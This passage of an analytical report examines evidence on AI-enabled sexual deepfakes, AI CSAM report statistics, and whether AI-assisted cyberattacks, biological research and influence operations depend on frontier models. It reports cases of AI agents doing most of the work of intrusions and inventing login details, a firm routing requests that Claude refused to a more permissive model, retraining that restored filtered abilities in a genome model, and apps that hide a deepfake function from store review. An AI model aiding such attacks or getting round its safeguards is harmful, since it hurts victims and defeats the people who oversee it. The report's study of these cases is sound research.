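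Few of the targets were famous. Bouchaud and Semenzin found recognisable people in 3.6% of the requests to their demos, and AI Forensics had found public figures in 6% of Grok's images on X. Civitai's fine-tunes of real people, however, seem to depict mostly celebrities. The likely reason for the difference is that an image editor needs only one photograph, so it works as well on a classmate or colleague as on a film star.

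However, the researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Some of the 655 requests may not have been attempts to make NCII, since the picture may have shown nobody real or an adult who had consented.

The 73% also shouldn't be taken as the share of all image-editing requests that are sexual. People who want to remove a background can use almost any tool, while those whose requests Gemini or ChatGPT has refused have a reason to try one demo after another. Because the decoys always failed, a determined user might have sent several versions of the same request, and the researchers could not count users without account data. They regard 73% as a lower bound for the share of explicit content that such demos process, since they had not advertised their own as sexual. That is plausible for demos labeled as sexual, but one week of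 traffic to a few decoys can't establish a minimum for other demos.

### Were the tested editors fine-tunes?

Bouchaud and Semenzin don't name the nine models, so their report doesn't show whether these were general releases or community fine-tunes. They note that Hugging Face also hosts models made specifically to undress people, but they chose these nine by ranking in the general image-editing category, not by searching for sexual tools.

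The best available clue is a secondary account, Vaswani's (2026) *Most Hugging Face Image Editors Can Create Deepfake Nudes, Report Finds*. Vaswani writes that the models' makers presented them as general-purpose editors. She also cites Leonie Oehmig, who studies deepfake abuse at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, as saying that sexual material in training data scraped from the internet was enough to let the models create deepfake nudes. Kamachee and colleagues give the same explanation for the misuse of earlier image generators.

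Most of the seven were therefore probably general models whose original training had included sexual images. A general-purpose label doesn't prove this, because somebody could have merged a sexual fine-tune into an ordinary editor, and the code behind a demo can load a LoRA without the user knowing. But the test does show that the user doesn't need to fine-tune anything.

The nine models were not necessarily frontier models either. The audit tested whether a model would undress someone in an image, not how well it performed other tasks. An image editor of modest ability could do this more easily than a far more capable one if only the weaker model had sexual images in its training data.

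### Face-swap apps

Many people who make sexual deepfakes never choose a model, because they use a phone app. Daffalla and colleagues tested face-swap apps, which their makers usually advertise for jokes and pictures with friends. These apps put a face from one photograph onto a body in another, and the result can be NCII if the second photograph shows a naked person.

The researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores and found 420 listings. They excluded 265, mostly because the app was unavailable, didn't work or couldn't swap faces between two photographs of the user's choice. They tested the remaining 155 by hand with four pairs of AI-generated images of men and women with lighter and darker skin.

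Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) completed the swap with all four nude images. Another 30 blocked all four, and 16 blocked some but not others. Half of those 16 blocked every pair except one showing someone with darker skin, which suggests that their nudity filters worked less reliably for people with darker skin. The most popular app in the study, with over 100 million Android installations, did not block the pair showing a darker-skinned man.

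In Apple's store, 80% of the tested apps lacked safeguards, compared with 59% in Google's. The researchers suggest that store policy might explain the difference. At the time of the study, Google required generative AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of this kind. The researchers found no significant link between an app's popularity and its safety.

None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned making nude images, which makes abuse harder to detect from the outside. The 70% is the share of tested apps that would accept nude images, and doesn't measure how often people misuse them. It also excludes apps that the researchers couldn't test. Among 50 excluded apps that offered only ready-made pictures for the user's face, 22 had sexually suggestive ones and none had nude ones.

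Face swapping requires a less capable model than digitally undressing someone, because the user supplies the image of a naked body and the software doesn't need to have learned what one looks like. Daffalla and colleagues note that early deepfakes used generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, to swap faces. Face swapping can therefore produce sexual deepfakes without a frontier model or a community fine-tune of a general image generator.

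### How large is the market for nudify apps?

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, investigated the app stores three times in 2026. In January, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reported 64 apps that could undress a woman in a photograph or show her in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. The researchers tested the apps on photographs of women who don't exist and, in January, used only the free features.

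Many of the apps were general image or video editors and face-swap apps rather than products that advertised undressing. One was a Polish company's app for trying on clothes, with more than 10 million downloads. A company representative agreed that the app "should not behave in this way" and said the company had strengthened content detection in the Android version. Other apps offered ready-made effects for removing clothes, which was almost certainly deliberate. The term "nudify app" in such studies includes both products built for abuse and ordinary editors without adequate safeguards.

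The October investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026), used test accounts for a 13-year-old boy on both companies' app stores, with and without parental controls. The researchers tested the first 15 results for each search term on a list and found 135 nudify apps that the accounts could download. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, these apps had 5.5 billion downloads and had earned $3.9 billion.

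Those totals include all downloads of each app and all payments for it, whatever people used it for. AppMagic also counts people who download a photo editor to remove red eyes or subscribe to it for its filters, so the data can't show how many people used the undressing function or how much they paid for it.

The totals from the three investigations can't show a trend either. The 64 apps in January had 705 million downloads. *Dangerous by Design* (Tech Transparency Project), the second investigation, listed apps with 483 million, and the apps on the third list had 5.5 billion. Cumulative downloads of the same apps cannot fall, so these changes must partly reflect which apps each search found. A few very popular editors could explain most of the jump in October.

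Traffic to websites built to make these images is a cleaner measure. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. Some visitors may have left without making anything, so the figure isn't a count of images or victims.

Survey results vary widely. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, reported by the Daily Herald, more than half said they had used a nudification tool to create at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims. A letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 6% of young people said someone had targeted them with AI-generated NCII. Differences in wording and participants could explain some of this gap, but it's too large to treat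 either figure as the true rate. Chad Steel, who led the George Mason survey, said many teenagers reach these services through websites or messaging apps, which app-store figures leave out.

### Apps with a hidden function

An app's store page may not show what the app does. In November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of apps that AI Forensics had traced through advertisements and website settings. According to Gangwar's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, the apps posed as language tutors, pet-photo editors or workout coaches. After installation, they contacted a server that determined whether they showed the harmless version or a deepfake generator. One apparent trigger for the generator was arriving through an explicit advertisement on one of Meta's platforms.

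The researchers identified 444 connected apps, but 林 (2026) explained in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that not all were available at the same time. On 11 September, 27 were in Google's store and 21 in Apple's. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the web content they displayed. It removed 19.

The size of the advertising campaign is uncertain too. AI Forensics used features such as wording to link more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 to the network. According to Senator Wyden's office, Meta counted just over 3,000 linked to the web domains that WIRED had given it. The two methods could capture different advertisements, and neither count measures how many people used the apps.

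### Which models are behind the apps?

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer releases an open-weight model, other people create sexual variants and share them on model-hosting sites, and app makers build products with them. This would make many nudify apps commercial front ends for community fine-tunes.

The app investigations don't show what share of the market relies on general models without fine-tuning, because they tested what the apps produced and didn't identify the models behind them. An operator could be using a sexual fine-tune, an unmodified open editor, face-swap software or another company's hosted model. The model names shown to users don't reliably identify the underlying model. One popular app in the Tech Transparency Project's January test offered a numbered video model under the app's own brand, but the company may have trained that model itself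 or renamed someone else's.

When an app sends photographs to a remote server, examining the app may not reveal which model it uses either. The operator can also switch models without updating the app, so a correct identification could soon be out of date.

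## Can the available counts show which kind of model causes most abuse?

Investigators often can't tell which model an app uses, so another place to look is large databases of abuse reports. The most quoted figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it. Members of the public can report too, but companies sent over 99% of the 21.3 million reports counted in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

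More than 1.5 million of those reports had some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This figure is not a count of AI-made images, or even of cases of people misusing AI.

### What is in the 1.5 million?

An early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a web page on the subject, divides the reports as follows.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | What remains unknown |
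|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million | Where on the web the files came from |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | 12,000+ | Whether a model made any of it |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ | Which model made it, and how many users only possessed it |
| Users trying to generate AI CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | Which model they used, and whether it produced anything |
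| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ | Which model they used, and whether they altered the file |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | Which model they used |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | 133,000+ | Almost everything |

None of the categories identifies the model that generated an image. Only 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, less than 0.5%, clearly concern finished AI CSAM that users possessed. Even in those cases, the user may have downloaded the image from someone else.

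NCMEC also gives a combined figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. This matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000, so about four fifths of it comes from the category without text prompts. On its web page, NCMEC writes that users in that category "engage or alter" a CSAM file, but in its March announcement it writes that they "alter or manipulate" one. Someone who uploads an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot fits the first description but not necessarily the second, and may not have made any AI CSAM.

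The phrase "without text prompts" is also ambiguous. It could mean that users wrote no prompt, or that companies left the prompt out of their reports. There is some reason to suspect the second, because xAI has since begun to include image-generation prompts in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

Totals for individual companies don't show which models were used either. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* lists over 135,000 reports from xAI in 2025 and 2,838 from a smaller company, Invoke AI. These companies reported the material, but their own models may not have made it.

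### What Amazon's 99.6% refers to

Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its CSAM reports concerned AI-generated material. Before training its models, the company scanned images and videos from the public web for files whose hashes, or digital fingerprints, resembled those of known abuse images. It removed the matches and reported them. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) made the origin of the reports public in January 2026.

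In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that most of the files its scans had flagged were not CSAM. After human review, the company confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 flagged items and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.6%) as false positives.

The 99.6% figure covers only the items flagged in training data, and it doesn't apply to other companies' reports. Amazon's website lists 1,120,171 reports from all its services in 2025, of which 26,500 concerned confirmed CSAM, so 97.6% of its reports overall did not.

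The scanner misjudged far less than 99.6% of the harmless files it checked. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. Even if there were only one billion, 1.09 million false alarms would be an error rate of about 0.11%, and the rate would be lower with more items. When nearly everything in a collection is harmless, even a scanner that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches to avoid missing real ones.

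A later version of NCMEC's page gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000 and doesn't mention Amazon. NCMEC doesn't explain the change, but subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the original total leaves 400,000. The category for reports with too little information has grown from 133,000 to 200,000. The categories in the earlier breakdown added up to only about 1.43 million, and this increase closes most of the gap between that sum and the original total.

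Childlight, a child-safety research institute, compared the smaller total with the 4,700 reports of 2023, which led to the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). But NCMEC didn't give companies a way to flag AI-generated files on its form until October 2023, so the 2023 figure is probably too low. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) also points out that the reports don't represent unique victims or images.

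### How the figures misled the public

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the misunderstanding to a July 2025 New York Times article. Under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", it reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of that year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and none of Amazon's involved AI-generated CSAM, so at least 78% of the total did not. For six months, journalists still repeated the figure as evidence of a surge in AI-generated CSAM, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

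Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed AI companies and NCMEC for an earlier study, blames the reporting form as well as Amazon. The form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to its documentation, ticking the box meant a file was believed to be AI-generated. But companies also ticked it for text prompts asking for CSAM, for uploads of existing CSAM and for material found in training data. They could explain in a text field, but didn't have to.

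NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form, but that companies decide what to put in it. Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes. Amazon told Engadget it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC said it learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

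Pfefferkorn's correction of the Amazon figure was right, but her conclusion that there "never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM" looks too strong given the breakdown NCMEC published two months later. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, and Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. AI-related reports from other sources grew between sixfold and elevenfold in 2025, depending on how many of Amazon's reports were among the 67,000. That is a large increase in reports, but it doesn't show how many more images people made.

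### Why some models are easier to count

Even an accurate count of reports would underrepresent models run offline. An American company that finds CSAM on its hosted model must report it. NCMEC may learn of material made offline only if the images later reach a platform that detects them, and the platform may not notice that they are AI-generated. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports they received, while companies had flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated.

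This difference in detection could reverse the ranking of hosted and offline models. If operators of hosted models reported one in ten attempts to make AI CSAM, and only one in a thousand offline attempts led to a report, equal numbers of reports would mean that offline attempts were a hundred times as common. These rates are hypothetical because nobody knows the real ones.

Companies also differ in how hard they look for abuse. Meta told the Senate committee that it files many reports because it invests in detection, not because its apps have a worse problem. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but Amazon's reports did rise from about 31,000 to 1.1 million in a year for reasons unrelated to abuse of its models.

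xAI had already sent over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April, when its head of government affairs for the Americas, Fernández (2026), wrote to the committee. That is about three times its average daily rate in 2025. Users may have misused Grok more, or xAI may have got better at noticing, and the letter doesn't separate uploads, prompts and generated images.

The number of reports also differs from the number of users reported. By January 2026, xAI had resubmitted its earlier reports with fuller details, covering 28,255 users. If these include nearly all of its 135,000 reports from 2025, each user accounted for almost five on average. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, and notes that several can concern the same user or the same piece of content.

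Hotlines that search for material themselves have a different bias. Internet Watch Foundation analysts will mostly see the output of open models on dark-web forums whose members avoid cloud services. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These totals don't show which models caused the increase.

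Outsiders could estimate that Grok made up to 3 million sexualised images because it posted its images publicly. If xAI had sent each image privately to the person who asked for it, as most nudify websites do, outsiders would have had nothing to sample. Downloads of fine-tunes are visible too, but they don't measure how many images people made with them.

### The main figures side by side

| Figure | Unit | Period | Definition | Who counted | Model identified? |
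|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (NCMEC) | Reports | 2025 | Any link between generative AI and child sexual exploitation | NCMEC, mostly from companies' reports | No |
| 7,000+ (NCMEC) | Reports | 2025 | Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | NCMEC, from reports | No |
| 158,000+ (NCMEC) | Images and videos | 2023 to 2025 | Files that staff judged to be AI-generated | NCMEC staff | No |
| 75,027 (OpenAI) | Reports | January to June 2025 | CSAM or child endangerment on OpenAI's platforms | OpenAI | No, only the service |
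| 8,029 (Internet Watch Foundation) | Images and videos | 2025 | Realistic AI CSAM | The foundation's analysts | No |
| 1.8 million+ (Conger and colleagues) | Images | 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 | Sexualised images of women posted by Grok on X | AI models, with checks by reporters | Yes |
| 34,439 (Hawkins and colleagues) | Models | November 2022 to December 2024 | Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | Researchers | Yes, but not what people made with them |
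| About 655 (Bouchaud and Semenzin) | Requests | One week in 2026 | Requests to undress or sexualise the person in a picture | A language model, with checks by researchers | No, the demos were decoys |
| 5.5 billion (Tech Transparency Project) | Downloads | All time, as of October 2026 | All downloads of 135 apps that could undress people | AppMagic | No |

Only the figures for Grok and Civitai identify the models. The Grok figure is a number of images and the Civitai figure is a number of files for making images, so they can't be compared directly. To find the share of abuse that fine-tunes cause, researchers would need to count the same thing, such as images or victims, in the same way for every kind of model.

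### Do fine-tunes account for "most" abuse?

The claim is strongest for AI CSAM on offender forums. Members prefer open systems, so most of the AI CSAM there very likely comes from open-weight models. It is less certain that most of it involves a community fine-tune, because some newer models can copy a child's likeness without one.

Fine-tunes for making celebrity deepfakes are widely available, but the evidence doesn't show how many sexual images people made with them. Those on Civitai had almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024. The total would be 150,000 sexual images if one download in a hundred led to a single image, and 150 million if every download led to ten. AI Forensics found public figures in 6% of Grok's images, which would be about 260,000 of the 4.4 million posted during its nine-day surge, though not all of these were sexual. Fine-tunes could therefore have produced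 fewer sexual images of celebrities than Grok did in that surge, or hundreds of times as many. They may well have been the leading source before then, but nobody has shown that they produced most celebrity deepfakes, and nobody has measured how many came from face-swap software, another large source.

Abuse among schoolchildren fits the claim worst. NCMEC describes classmates using nudify apps to make and spread images, but doesn't say how often. Most of these cases almost certainly don't involve a fine-tune made to depict the victim, since the apps need only a photograph. But the apps may run sexual fine-tunes themselves, so fine-tunes could still have a large hidden role. The available surveys of young people cover what happened to them, not which model was responsible.

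Which kind of model produced more sexualised images depends on whether only images of real people count. If the share of Civitai images rated sexual or otherwise mature never fell below its early level of 41%, more than 16 million images in Wagner and Cetinic's data had such a rating. That would be several times the highest estimate for Grok. Most models on Civitai were community add-ons, so fine-tunes may well account for most of the sexual images in the public record. But many of those images show cartoon characters or people who don't exist.

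Grok, a hosted general model that needed no fine-tuning, has the largest measured total of abusive images of real people. This doesn't prove that general models cause most of this abuse, because nobody has counted what people make privately with nudify apps or on their own computers. The claim that fine-tunes cause most NCII also remains unproven.

### What data would settle it?

Police could provide the most direct evidence by recording whether each AI CSAM or NCII image on a seized device came from a hosted service, an unmodified open model or a fine-tune, and noting any LoRA named in the metadata. In a random sample of 400 cases, the margin of error for each share would be about five percentage points, enough to tell 60% from 50%.

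Missing metadata would be a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose investigators traced 40% of the cases to fine-tunes and 30% to other tools, and could not trace the remaining 30%. The true share for fine-tunes could then be anywhere from 40% to 70%, however many cases they examined. Seized devices also come only from people who get caught, and users of hosted services may be easier to catch because the services' operators keep logs. Researchers would therefore have to compare the results with surveys of victims.

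Better reporting forms would help with hosted models. Companies could fill in separate fields for material found in training data, uploads, refused requests and finished images, instead of ticking a single checkbox. For finished images, they could also name the model, its version and any add-on. Reforms so far have been more limited. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon now has people check its detections before reporting them and includes the files and their web addresses in its reports, while xAI adds details about the user.

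Even a perfect reporting form wouldn't capture what people do offline, but it would separate attempts to make images from images actually made. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to break down the reports by company. He also asked how many mentioned AI CSAM, including the use of nudify apps, and how many of those sent to police in his home state of Georgia concerned incidents at schools. For the school cases, investigators would also need the app's name and its operator's records of which model was running at the time.

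## Which kinds of misuse depend on frontier models?

A kind of misuse depends on frontier models only if it would have failed, or taken much more effort, with a weaker one. We can't establish this just from the fact that a criminal used a frontier model, since people tend to use the best tool they can get even when a worse one would do. Image generators of modest ability were good enough to make sexual forgeries by 2022, so we can't generalise from this abuse to crimes that demand more skill.

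Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. Companies can read their own logs, so these reports usually identify the model, unlike most counts of sexual abuse. But a company sees little of what people do with anyone else's models. It also chooses which cases to publish, and it benefits if readers conclude that its models are powerful and its safeguards work.

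### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80–90% of the work. The group broke into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

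Anthropic writes that the campaign relied on abilities that models had lacked, or barely had, a year earlier, such as following complex instructions and working through many steps with little supervision. If that is right, a model from late 2024 could not have automated so much of the attack. Some independent security researchers were sceptical, saying that agents were not much more effective than hacking tools that had existed for decades and that the group had also used common open-source tools. Nobody disputes that the group used Claude, but these researchers question how much it added.

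Better-documented cases followed in 2026. The table includes three from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The Mexican case comes from a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, and the last case comes from Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

| Attackers | Models | Reported outcome | Who found it |
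|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Claude | More than 20 organisations targeted, over 300,000 national identity records stolen from one of them | Anthropic |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Claude | Data stolen from about 200 customers of a single software company | Anthropic |
| One French-speaking activist | Claude, through stolen access keys | 42 political and related organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Anthropic |
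| Small activist group in Mexico | Claude and ChatGPT | At least nine government agencies breached, over 195 million identities and tax records stolen | Gambit Security, an outside firm |
| Russian-speaking hackers | Frontier and locally hosted models | French websites targeted, with no human involved in the intrusion | Google |

The harm was serious and consisted mainly of stolen data, which criminals used for extortion and the activist used to expose political opponents. The Mexican total exceeds the country's population, so it can't be a count of individual victims. Attackers' AI can also cause damage by mistake. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes an intrusion at an Australian utility in which Claude made a firewall unreachable while trying to change its settings.

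All the hacking cases Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Haiku is the smallest of these, while recent versions of Opus are close to the frontier. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be part of the explanation, but Mythos is also not available to the general public, and Anthropic can only report misuse that it notices. Some attackers wanted more capability than they had. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time.

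According to Anthropic, none of the operations relied on a technique that was new to defenders. Instead, the models let one person do work that had previously taken a team. A skilled team with a weaker model could probably have carried out many of the same attacks more slowly, but the lone activist probably could not have attacked 42 organisations with one.

Finding unknown software flaws, called zero-days, seems to depend more directly on a model's ability. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, reports the first case Google knows of in which criminals exploited a zero-day with a program probably developed with AI. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from an average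 of eight a month in 2025, but these figures include attacks made without AI. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of two software fixes in October 2026. Most were probably AI-generated, and most did not work.

Researchers disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic concludes that AI has closed the gap between state hackers and lone criminals. In an earlier study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it found that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised AI agents rather than by technical skill. Talos, a research group at Cisco, examined chat logs that careless attackers had left on computers. It found that novices could produce attack tools that technically worked, but the tools were limited and the novices struggled to improve them. Experts achieved far more with the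 same kind of help.

Much of this disagreement could come from how the cases were selected. Anthropic's 2026 report presents its most notable cases, which leaves out most novices who failed, while the logs that Talos found include failures. Skill in directing agents may also be replacing skill in programming, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. AI did attack work itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to 17 November (45%). The increase fits the view that autonomous attacks required better models. However, companies may also have become more eager to publish such cases, and only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

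Only 119 of the 289 entries name a model, and some of the most serious recent reports give little information about which kind of model the attackers used. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) counts five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes a break-in at an internet provider that spread to three servers in 13 minutes.

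Tests can provide evidence that incident reports lack. In Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a leading frontier model completed every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, uses the result to argue for more spending on them. The report also found meaningful offensive ability in both American and Chinese models, and warns that testing a model without the software tools around it understates the danger. So the case for dependence on frontier models is strong if "frontier" means a recent, highly capable general model. It is much weaker if the word means only the two or three best current models, since open models catch up with earlier frontier models.

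### Biological weapons

Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with help from AI. The evidence comes from experiments on uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without one, and from a few cases in which scientists used models for worrying research.

The most realistic experiment took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted five practical tasks, such as growing cells, that together modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which four people (5.2%) achieved with language models and five (6.6%) achieved with the internet alone.

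This result rules out a dramatic effect, but so few people in either group succeeded that it can't rule out a moderate one. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

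Novices gain much more from language models when they work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets had experts' scores for comparison, and novices with language models beat the experts on three of them.

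The two studies are compatible, because someone can get a good written explanation of a procedure from a model and still contaminate the sample or lack the right equipment. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about the whole task, while the computer study shows that lack of knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle. Both studies tested models that are now old. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its newest models.

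Unlike these experiments, the recorded cases involve trained scientists. Anthropic describes five cases and does not allege that any of the researchers meant to cause harm. Their work was dual-use, meaning it could contribute to either medicine or weapons. In all five, the researchers accessed Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In one case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about viruses related to smallpox.

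Two of the cases involved attempts to make viruses more dangerous. In one, a researcher planning such work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safeguards on the stronger models confined the researcher to older and smaller ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judges that these gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In the other case, a company that resold virologists access to AI models built software to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

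These cases show that some scientists in sensitive fields want the strongest models badly enough to evade restrictions. They also suggest that a weaker model is a handicap for expert work, although that judgment comes from the company that sells the stronger ones. None of the cases shows that a novice came closer to making a weapon.

### Small models built for biology

Some of the most relevant biological models are specialized. They learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can propose sequences that a chatbot could not. Bengio and colleagues cite an assessment that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools. About 62% of those high-risk tools were fully open. Another survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

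In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used such a model to design complete new virus genomes. They fine-tuned Evo, an open family of models trained on DNA, on the genomes of related viruses that infect bacteria. They then built and tested several hundred of the proposed genomes in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and might one day help to treat infections.

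The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, one seventieth as many as the general model Kimi K3. In this case, a small specialised model adapted with a narrow dataset did something that nobody had achieved with a frontier chatbot. This is the closest biological parallel to a community fine-tune, but an expert laboratory adapted the model, chose which designs to test and built them, and a novice with the same model would still lack the skills to do so.

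Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this precaution in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. They measured this on a computer and made no viruses. As with image generators trained without pornography, filtering the data makes misuse harder but does not prevent it.

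A general model could also make specialised models easier to use, for instance by writing the code to run them. A dangerous project might then need both kinds, in which case the risk would come from the two together.

### Influence operations

In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two covert political campaigns, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was Russian and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The other was Iranian and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

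The Russian operation illustrates the difference between using a frontier company's model and depending on it. Its operators mostly asked ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material, though they did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also ran a supposed research centre whose local staff did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what the centre published appeared to be these employees' own research.

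OpenAI nevertheless put the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators owed this reach mainly to people and news outlets. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts. The operators also claimed some successes in their reports, but they had an obvious motive to impress their superiors.

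Anthropic's nine influence cases also suggest that influence operations depend little on frontier models. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, most of which attracted little visible interest. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached far more people because it could broadcast on a local radio station. Writing text was not the main obstacle in either case. A much weaker model could have drafted most of this material, though perhaps with more errors in less common languages.

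Persuading people in conversation may require more capability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. The effects below are in points on that scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

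| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and could choose the topics and earn large bonuses. AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When AI had to match the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

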